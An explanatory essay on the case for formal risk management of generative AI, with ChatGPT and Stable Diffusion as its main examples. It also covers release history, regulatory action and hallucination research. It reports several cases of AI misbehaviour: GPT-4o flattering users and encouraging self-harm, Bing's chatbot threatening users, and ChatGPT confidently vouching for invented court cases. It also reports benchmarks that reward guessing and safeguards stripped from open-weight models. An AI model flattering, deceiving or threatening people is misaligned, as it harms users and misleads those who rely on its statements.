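# ChatGPT, Stable Diffusion and the case for formal risk management of generative AI

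## How these systems produce output, and what risk management means

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces new text, images, audio or video resembling its training data. ChatGPT, a service run by OpenAI, writes text in response to typed requests. Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, makes images from written descriptions. Such systems sometimes produce output that harms people, such as a false statement that a reader acts on or a fake photograph of a real person. Risk management is the organised work of finding possible harms, judging how much they matter and deciding what to do about them. It falls mainly to the developer, which builds a model, and the deployer, which puts it to use in a product or an organisation. What each can do depends on how the model produces its output and who holds the model after release.

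### Writing text one token at a time

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. In the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text from websites, books and articles, and the model predicts each token from those before it. It learns a probability $p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$, where $s_t$ is the next token, $s_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its predictions. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. *RLP* (2025), a paper that proposes an addition to this procedure, still describes next-token prediction as the standard objective for the first stage.

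To write a reply, the model takes the user's request and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After the words "the patient is allergic to", the model will likely give "penicillin" a high probability, whether or not this patient has ever reacted to the drug. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards body's volume on generative AI, attributes both accurate and inaccurate statements to this process of statistical prediction.

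After the first stage of training, a model only continues text, and may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good replies and then on human preferences. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual way to train on preferences. People rank several outputs, and a separate reward model learns from the rankings to predict what people will prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its replies get higher predicted scores. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) analyses, the score is $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that the network computes from the request $x$ and the reply $y$, and $\eta$ is the list of learned weights that the reward model uses to add them up.

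A single number has to represent accuracy, tone, caution and everything else a rater might care about. Raters who miss a false statement will reward it along with the rest of the reply, so *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls human approval a flawed proxy for good behaviour. Rewards can be more reliable in mathematics and programming, where a rule can compare the output with a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) contrasts these checkable rewards with older rewards based on preferences. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which improves results on hard problems, but this reasoning is also generated text and can contain errors.

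Bengio and colleagues use ChatGPT to illustrate the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The difference matters in practice because a developer can add a filter or a search tool to a system without retraining its models.

### Turning noise into an image

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step. The original Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, a smaller array of numbers called a latent, because working on every pixel would take far more computation. Reducing the computation in this way was the main contribution of *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind the system.

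In training, an encoder compresses a picture into its latent. The training software then adds random noise, in amounts that grow over a series of steps until almost nothing of the picture remains. The central component, the denoiser, receives a noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and a numerical encoding $c$ of the accompanying text, and estimates the noise $\epsilon$ that the software added. Training reduces the average squared error, which *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) gives as $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$.

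Generation reverses this process, and *BoxDiff* (2023) describes the steps. The program starts with a latent of pure random noise, and a text encoder converts the user's prompt into numbers. The denoiser estimates the noise in the latent, and the program removes some of it. After many repetitions, a decoder expands the result into a full-size image. At every step, a mechanism called cross-attention feeds the encoded prompt into the denoiser's calculation. The same prompt produces a different picture if the starting noise is different.

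The prompt steers the noise towards pictures that resemble training images with similar descriptions. No step checks whether the scene took place or whether anyone shown in it agreed to be depicted.

### Hosted services and open weights

ChatGPT is a hosted service. The model runs on computers that OpenAI controls, and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. OpenAI can therefore monitor for misuse, block requests, close accounts, and replace or withdraw the model for everyone. A developer that releases open weights, as happened with Stable Diffusion, publishes the model's learned parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run, copy and change the model without telling the developer. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to releases that include the training data and code. For risk management, the most important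 distinction is between models that people can only query and models that they can download.

Two OpenAI releases show that a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not one whose weights it has published. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights it published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and reports more than 3 million downloads a month for the open model. A site that distributes models can delete a page, which deters casual users, but existing copies still work. Publishing a model's weights is therefore irreversible, while a developer that keeps a model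 closed can still open it later.

Safeguards are also weaker in open-weight models. Users can leave out a filter that sits outside the model, and further training can undo safeguards in the weights, even by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that training on harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training. Corrections reach only the users who choose to install them.

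None of this makes open release a mistake. Outside researchers can examine an open model far more closely than a hosted one, speakers of small languages can adapt it, and a hospital can run it on its own machines without sending patient records elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. But Tse and colleagues conclude that developers need more cautious limits before an open release than before a hosted one, because developers can correct so little afterwards. Several of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, so their conclusion deserves some extra credit for applying to one of their own sponsors.

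### From a false answer to a harmed patient

Suppose a hospital pays for access to a hosted language model and builds a tool on it to summarise patient records. One forty-page record mentions a severe reaction to penicillin on page 31, but the summary says "no known drug allergies", a common phrase in such documents. A doctor reads the summary and prescribes a penicillin antibiotic, and the patient ends up in intensive care. NIST gives a similar example, in which a false summary of patient information leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment.

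The flaw here is the model's tendency to confidently state things that the record contradicts. A flaw is a property of a system that can produce harmful output, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet, and this one existed before the doctor opened the file. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same broad sense. What happened to the patient is an "incident", a term the paper reserves for a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy.

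NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as the likelihood of a harmful event combined with the severity of its consequences, a definition adapted from international standards. Risk depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself, so a flaw that is dangerous in one tool may carry very little risk in another that summarises film reviews. NIST observes that a model's developer often does not know how others will use it, and that a deployer may not realise that its own use brings dangers the developer never considered.

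Three parties could have prevented the harm. The developer could have measured how often the model contradicts a document it is given, trained it to do so less, told customers the result, or held back the release. The hospital, which knew the summaries would guide prescriptions, could have copied allergies directly from the record's structured field without using the model, or had the tool show the source page beside every statement. The doctor could have checked the record. But a hospital that relies on the doctor alone is relying on the check most likely to fail, because doctors are short of time and, as Bengio and colleagues warn, people tend to trust wrong outputs when they are presented fluently and confidently.

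Each of these measures is a treatment, meaning that it lowers a risk. To see how treatments combine, suppose the tool writes 120,000 summaries a year and one in every thousand misstates an allergy, which makes 120 errors. Software that compares each summary with the allergy field catches 108 of them. Doctors notice half of the remaining 12, so six errors a year go unnoticed, and some fraction of those will injure someone. The risk that remains after treatment is called the residual risk. Patients bear this risk, although they had no part in the decision. The estimate is rather optimistic because it assumes that doctors stay as alert as before. A doctor who knows that software has already compared the allergies will probably look less carefully.

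Whether six is acceptable depends on the hospital's risk tolerance, the level of risk it has decided in advance to accept. A tolerance of zero is rarely a serious option. NIST cautions that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive because it draws resources away from the dangers that matter most. It also says that if severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

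A risk tolerance becomes useful once people can measure against it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers translate their risk tolerance into indicators of the level of risk and targets for the treatments, and a deployer can do the same. If the hospital will accept one unnoticed error a year, and doctors still notice half of the errors that reach them, the software can let through only two errors out of 120. The hospital's engineers can therefore test whether it catches 118, up from 108 now.

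### What makes risk management formal

A conscientious pharmacist could do much of this on her own initiative, and many organisations depend on such people. Risk management becomes formal when the organisation writes down its criteria before it knows the results, names the person responsible for each risk, keeps records and reviews its decisions at set times. Before the tool's first day, the hospital would put in writing how many allergy errors are too many and that the chief pharmacist has the authority to switch the tool off. A risk register, which lists risks with their priorities, owners and planned treatments, would record what the hospital knew and what residual risk it accepted. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires a documented risk-management system for the applications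 it classes as high-risk.

It matters most that an organisation sets its risk limit before it pays for a system and announces a launch date. After that, almost any test result can look tolerable to the people who would have to cancel. They can still go ahead if a limit was set beforehand, but they have to overrule a written commitment. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, no AI developer explicitly set its risk tolerance this way in early 2025. Developers' choice of safeguards implied a tolerance, but outsiders mostly could not tell what it was. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still describe risk tolerances in AI as often implicit in company policy and practice.

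Review is necessary partly because hosted models change. When the developer replaces the model behind the hospital's tool, earlier measurements no longer describe the tool in use, so someone has to be responsible for noticing the change.

The common alternative is to fix faults as complaints arrive. This is cheap, deals with faults that have occurred, and catches problems that planning would not have foreseen. A formal process also needs complaints as evidence for its reviews. But relying on complaints alone means that repairs usually start after the harm. It also depends on people noticing errors, and the patient in intensive care may never learn that a summary left out page 31. Ten complaints might reflect ten errors or ten thousand, and whoever is on duty has to decide, under pressure and without an agreed limit, whether ten is too many. Above all, this approach assumes that someone can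 fix every copy of the model. The developer can do so if the model is hosted. If the hospital had downloaded an open-weight model instead, the developer could publish a corrected version the same afternoon, but the old copy would keep writing summaries until someone at the hospital replaced it.

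## Why rapid public release made the flaws urgent

In 2019 OpenAI took nine months to release a language model that it considered risky. By the end of 2022 anyone could use a far stronger one by opening an account, and anyone with a good graphics card could run an image generator at home. Developers knew about many of the flaws before each launch, but these faster, wider releases exposed far more people to the flaws and left far less time to respond.

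### From staged release to open access

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several coherent paragraphs. It feared people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, so it published only a much smaller version. OpenAI called this an experiment in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and said it was not sure the decision was right. In May it settled on "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions with time to study each one, while selected researchers worked with the largest.

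The full version of GPT-2 came out in November. By then, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of its text. The average was 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-largest version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. Another group of OpenAI's partners showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused it.

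OpenAI was also cautious with DALL-E 2, which makes images from descriptions. In February 2022 it invited 23 outside researchers to look for faults, according to a Vox article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, and in April it let in a limited number of trusted users. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that these users had made more than 3 million images by 18 May. Fewer than one in 2,000 of the images they downloaded or shared were flagged as possible rule violations, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. OpenAI planned to admit up to 1,000 more people a week, a pace at which reaching a million users would take about 19 years, but it hoped to speed up later.

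Stable Diffusion went from researchers to the public in about two weeks. The start-up Stability AI gave the code to just over a thousand researchers in August 2022 (ETCentric, *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*, 2022) and published the weights on 22 August. The model had leaked by then, and ActuIA reports that users of the forum 4chan were making nude images with it.

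Stable Diffusion's licence permitted commercial use and made ethical and legal use "your responsibility", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The package included a safety classifier to remove unwanted images, but users could easily adjust its settings. But CompVis, the research group behind the model, intended it "for research purposes only", according to its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The card warned that the training data contained adult material and was not fit for use in products without further safeguards. It also reported that the model had memorized some images that appeared repeatedly in the data, and that it often treated white and Western cultures as the default.

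In mid-November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science. Scientists quickly posted examples of authoritative-sounding nonsense it had written, and Meta took the demo down after three days.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November as a free "research preview". In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) listed ChatGPT's main flaws. It sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, a problem the company described as hard to fix. It also sometimes followed harmful instructions or showed bias, and OpenAI expected its content filter to miss some unsafe material. The company asked users to report problems, including kinds it did not yet know about, and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits.

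ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later, according to LIMSWiki. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) puts weekly use at about 200 million in the second half of 2024 and 900 million in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports more than 1 billion weekly users at the end of August 2026. That post was written for advertisers, which gave OpenAI a reason to emphasize a large audience, but the figure fits the earlier trend. CTV News (2026) reports a separate announcement of a billion users, which is not comparable because it covered all of OpenAI's products.

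### Bing's chatbot and the Italian block

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine Bing to people on a waiting list. In long conversations, it produced messages declaring love to a journalist and threatening other users. Microsoft blamed long sessions and, ten days after launch, limited each conversation to five questions.

The next month, on 20 March, a more ordinary software bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there.

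Besides citing the leak, the Garante objected in its order that OpenAI had not told people it was training models on their data and had shown no legal basis for doing so. It added that ChatGPT gave out false information about people and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using it. In April it set conditions for lifting the block, listed in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had to publish a clear notice, ask users their age and let people object to the use of their data. It also had to correct false statements about a person on request, or erase the data if correction was technically impossible. These rights also covered people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had made the changes due by then, and ChatGPT returned to Italy, although for corrections OpenAI could offer little more than a request form and further research.

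The investigation continued, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) imposed a fine of €15 million and a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI argued that it had released a research preview and had neither planned nor foreseen a major consumer service. On 11 January 2023, six weeks after the launch, the company began documenting its legal basis for using people's data, and it finished a first draft on 24 February.

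A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), concerned which country's regulator had authority. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024, and under EU rules Ireland then took the lead on cross-border cases. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. The judge held that it should have handed the whole case to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision. According to PPC Land (2026), no other launch of a generative AI system had led to a fine under the EU's data-protection law. OpenAI changed the product within a month of the emergency block, but three years of formal proceedings did not settle whether it had complied with the law.

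### The argument for acting before launch

The argument for formal risk management has five premises. When a system has hundreds of millions of users, rare faults happen daily. People can ask it for almost anything, so its developer cannot list the possible failures in advance. It harms some people who never chose to use it. Companies are under pressure to launch before they finish checking. And developers cannot take back a model's weights once they publish them. If all five hold, fixing faults after people complain will often be too late, so someone has to set limits and test against them before launch.

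Suppose one reply in 100,000 states a dangerous dose of a common medicine. A clinic whose chatbot writes 200 replies a day will give out a dangerous dose about once every 500 days. A service that writes a billion replies a day, which is one a day for each of a billion weekly users, will do so 10,000 times a day. An individual patient is no worse off using the large service, and the useful answers multiply too. But the total harm is far greater, and a repair too expensive for the clinic may be affordable for the large service's developer, who can spread the cost over a billion replies.

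Small tests will probably miss a fault that produces a dangerous dose in one of every 100,000 replies. If a tester reads 10,000 replies, the chance of seeing no dangerous dose is $(1-10^{-5})^{10{,}000}$, or about 90%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester would have to read about 300,000 replies.

ChatGPT clearly operates at this scale. Stable Diffusion may too, but nobody can count the pictures that people make on their own computers. The download page for one early version showed about 69,000 downloads in a month, and a single copy can produce any number of images.

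ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion both accept open-ended requests. McCallum (2023), in *Risk Management for AI Chatbots*, compares a chatbot with the web forms of the 1990s, which attackers tricked into revealing or deleting records. Programmers learned to neutralise the few special characters that made those attacks work. With a chatbot, any wording can be dangerous, and the same request can get a different answer each time. A deployer can reduce the problem by narrowing the audience, for instance to doctors who prove their identity, so it is less serious for a specialised tool than for a general service. It is most serious for Stable Diffusion, because users can retrain the model as well as choose the prompts.

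ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion can also harm people who never chose to use them. If ChatGPT invents a criminal record for a man who has no account, he can't protect himself by closing one, which is why the Italian conditions covered non-users. Stable Diffusion poses a more direct danger, since someone can use it to make a fake picture of a real person. Stability AI's licence makes the user responsible, so the person in the picture has to rely on the good conduct of whoever made it.

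The evidence for competitive pressure is weaker. McCallum wrote in June 2023 that companies were giving in to boards and shareholders who wanted a chatbot, but gave no figures. Stable Diffusion went from researchers to the public in two weeks, which was quick, but that alone does not show that rivals caused the haste. OpenAI's defence in Italy suggests another explanation for ChatGPT, that the company badly underestimated demand. The case for formal risk management can still hold without proof of competitive pressure. A company can set a limit in advance, such as a number of users beyond which it must complete certain checks, and this helps against poor forecasts as well as impatience.

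The case for acting early on Stable Diffusion rests mostly on the fact that its release could not be undone. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was able to get ChatGPT changed within a month, so the case for acting early there rests mostly on its scale. More of the risk management for a hosted service like ChatGPT can wait until after launch.

### What developers learned from release

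Many people in the field have drawn nearly the opposite lesson, that developers should release systems early because laboratories cannot find the faults that matter. Twenty-three testers, however skilled, will not think of everything that millions of people will ask. OpenAI called the launch of ChatGPT part of its "iterative deployment", in which each release informs the next, and it particularly wanted reports of harm from ordinary use. Delay also leaves people without a useful tool, and it may not protect anyone. While OpenAI was holding back GPT-2, it learned of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*.

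Open release allows outside scrutiny, which strengthens this case. The public could search Stable Diffusion's training images and check whether a suspicious picture was a copy. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever* accepts that OpenAI had to go more slowly because it was the first to release such a system, but argues that Stable Diffusion and its competitor Midjourney proved there was no need to keep DALL-E 2 closed for so long.

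Bing's chatbot is good evidence that developers can learn about a system's flaws by letting people use it. Its worst behaviour appeared in conversations much longer than a normal search session, and Microsoft found a partial remedy within days. But these users came from a waiting list, so Microsoft did not need to open the chatbot to everyone to discover the problem.

DALL-E 2's limited preview could reveal even rare faults. If one image in 100,000 had a particular fault, 3 million images would contain about 30 examples, which a small group of users could catch if they recognised the fault and reported it. OpenAI improved its filters during the preview. It later said it had also changed how the system responded to prompts such as "firefighter", so that the people in the pictures were more diverse. But the preview was a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because OpenAI had chosen users it trusted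 and had asked them not to share realistic faces.

ChatGPT gives the argument much less support. OpenAI listed false answers, bias and harmful replies as limitations on the first day, and *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an early account of what users found, describes weaknesses that ChatGPT shared with earlier language models. Most of the Italian objections concerned a missing notice, age check and legal documents, which a lawyer could have identified in October 2022, before the launch. The launch did show OpenAI how many people wanted such a service, which the company says it had not foreseen, but that hardly justifies skipping the checks.

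Stable Diffusion's developers had already described the adult material, the memorized images and the cultural bias. Public access had the real benefit of letting others study these flaws closely, but the results were hard to act on because Stability AI could not make people replace the copies they already had. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* reports that some people had used the model to make images of child sexual abuse.

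Developers do learn from release, but the early record mainly supports giving a hosted system to a limited group first, with someone ready to correct it. OpenAI saw no strong evidence that GPT-2 was misused, perhaps because the delay worked or because the model was too weak to be worth misusing, so the case doesn't show how much caution is worth. The company has since returned to gradual release for some products. According to its safety documentation, it opened its video generator Sora 2 through limited invitations and at first restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people.

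### Why official guidance came later

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. The timing was a coincidence, since Congress had ordered the framework in a 2020 law. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the public request for information, three workshops, concept paper and two drafts that preceded it. Most of that work was finished before ChatGPT was released. The framework defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which suits a credit-scoring program better than a chatbot. Its general procedures still applied, but each organisation had to work out how to apply them to invented facts or fake photographs.

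In October 2023, President Biden ordered NIST to draft further guidance, specific to generative AI, within 270 days. The Generative AI Profile appeared in July 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT launched. By then, ChatGPT had roughly 200 million weekly users. Italy had acted four months after the launch because it could use an existing data-protection law. NIST's two documents are voluntary, so a company could ignore both without penalty.

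## False statements presented as fact

Four years after ChatGPT's launch, language models still sometimes write plausible but incorrect answers. Researchers call false content stated with confidence a hallucination, although NIST prefers "confabulation". Some hallucinations contradict a document the user supplied, like the hospital summary that missed a penicillin reaction, and others contradict facts about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

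### Why training produces false statements

A model can state falsehoods because it repeats false text from its training data. But Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that certain models would hallucinate even if every sentence they learned from were true. They give the example of a sentence about a named woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should treat such sentences as fairly likely, because people write many of them. If the model generates its own, nearly all will be false, because far more such sentences are possible than are true.

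The result applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Roughly, a language model is calibrated if statements it gives a certain probability appear in real text about that often. The first stage of training pushes a model towards calibration, because a model that gives a group of statements too much or too little total probability can improve its predictions by correcting that total.

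In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument by comparing writing with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and judge whether it is valid. In their version of the task, half of the statements come from real text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are plausible errors drawn at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of these judgements that are wrong, and $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error when it writes, then

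$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their frequency in real text.

The proof deals separately with wrongly accepted errors and wrongly rejected truths. Each error has a weight of $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the judging task. The model accepts an error only if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so each accepted error contributes at least twice its weight to the errors in the model's writing. A calibrated model gives the statements it rejects about the right total probability, but the valid ones can contribute at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ to that total, so errors must make up the rest.

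For birthdays, the subtracted terms are small because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If nothing in the training data points to the correct date, the model can judge proposed dates little better than chance. The judging error is then close to one half, and the bound on the writing error is close to 1.

How often a model meets such a question depends on how many facts it saw only once in training. The reasoning goes back to a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data concern birthdays that appear there once, then about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same sort will be new to the model. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

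$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $\text{sr}$ is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a billion examples and a fifth of them seen once, the last two terms each take away about half a percentage point. A perfectly calibrated model would then give a wrong birthday at least 19% of the time. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, and models seldom get it wrong.

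The theorem assumes that each question has a single right answer, that the answers follow no pattern, and that users ask about the same things the training text covers. Real conditions are mostly worse, because training text contains errors and users ask about obscure subjects.

### What the theorem does not prove

Both papers state explicitly that hallucination can be avoided. The bounds apply to a model that is still calibrated, which usually means one that has completed only the first stage of training. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated, because "I don't know" is rare in real text. Later training can make a model less calibrated. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably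 less so afterwards.

More training data won't solve the problem by itself. Kalai and Vempala's bound under their weakest assumptions shrinks as the training data grows, which left open the possibility that enough data would be sufficient. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ruled this out within the same mathematical framework. They showed that hallucination depends on how often a model produces statements that are absent from its training data, and that a model which does so will very probably hallucinate however much data it has. But the framework assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum that nobody has written down.

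The theorem also doesn't explain invented publications, the best-known hallucinations. Books and articles are listed in catalogues, on personal web pages and in other people's references, so most occur more than once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala therefore found no statistical reason why a model must invent publications. The same probably holds for important court decisions, since later judgments cite them. Models more likely make these errors because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Such errors can become less common as models improve. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

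No statistical law requires a model to contradict a document it has been given. Kalai and Vempala point out that if software can check a summary against its source, it can discard the summaries that fail. A hospital could filter its summaries this way, provided that its software can detect a missing allergy.

### How tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models for the hallucination that remains after later training. Most of these tests count correct answers and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

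They propose a different rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a level of confidence that the instructions state in advance. If a model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% sure of its answer can then expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points, so it should abstain. Under plain accuracy scoring the same model can expect 0.6 points and should guess. It should guess even if it is only 5% sure.

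The group examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could still rank below a fair answer with factual errors. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the questions. O4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

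The theory that hallucinations persist because of how benchmarks are scored is convenient for OpenAI, which trains models to do well on those benchmarks and employed three of the four authors. The arithmetic is sound, but it is unproven that scoring is the main reason hallucinations persist, since nobody has changed the major benchmarks and watched what developers do. New scoring also would not settle how a model should behave in ordinary use, because people rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

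### Measured rates, and why they disagree

Published rates of false statements for 2026 models range from under 10% to over 80%, sometimes for the same model. The ranking of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two leading models from the middle of the year, reverses between a test by the company Vectara (reported by the website CodingFleet) and a test called AA-Omniscience (reported by the website Live in the Future).

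| Test | What the model does | What the rate counts | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Summarises a document that it is given | Summaries with claims that the document does not support | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions from memory | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 86% | 36% |

GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly. Of the other 43%, it gave a wrong answer 86% of the time instead of abstaining, which makes about 37 wrong answers per hundred questions. A test like Vectara's is more relevant to a hospital choosing a model to summarise records, while AA-Omniscience is more relevant to a student who asks questions without a search tool. Both sets of figures come through secondary websites, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

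The choice of denominator alone can more than double a hallucination rate. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, describes a deliberately hard test in 12 languages, with questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and responded that it was unsure on 55.2%. If it answered the rest correctly, a developer could defend a hallucination rate of 12% of all questions, 27% of the questions it attempted or 18% of those it did not get right.

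Grading also introduces errors. Some tests compare each answer with a list of accepted answers, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that a correct answer may be missing from the list. Other tests use a language model as the grader, which can accept a false answer that is stated confidently.

More recent reports from developers do not show a steady decline in false statements. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which its Claude Opus 5 model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on questions answered without outside sources. The new model therefore gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, although counting only the right answers would have shown an improvement.

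Tests of short questions are also a poor guide to how finished products that search the web perform. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC studied such products in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and graded about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing faults in 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. The 45% includes true statements with a missing or misleading source, so it is not a hallucination rate. The journalists collected the answers in mid-2025, and all four products have changed since.

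### The record in court filings

Unlike tests, court filings provide a public record of false statements that people relied on. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them and imposed a $5,000 fine (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had assured him that it was.

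The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions involving AI hallucinations from around the world. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill.

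In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reports that he recorded his hundredth UK case in October. He knew of two or three in February 2025 and had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. People without a lawyer account for 64% of the cases and legal professionals for 18%, while the rest are mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals have the largest share of cases, at 24%, and the High Court has 17%.

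Senior professionals make the same mistake. In a High Court dispute, a senior crown prosecutor relied on a precedent that did not exist. According to a Guardian report quoted by the blogger guestposter (2026) in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two senior judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

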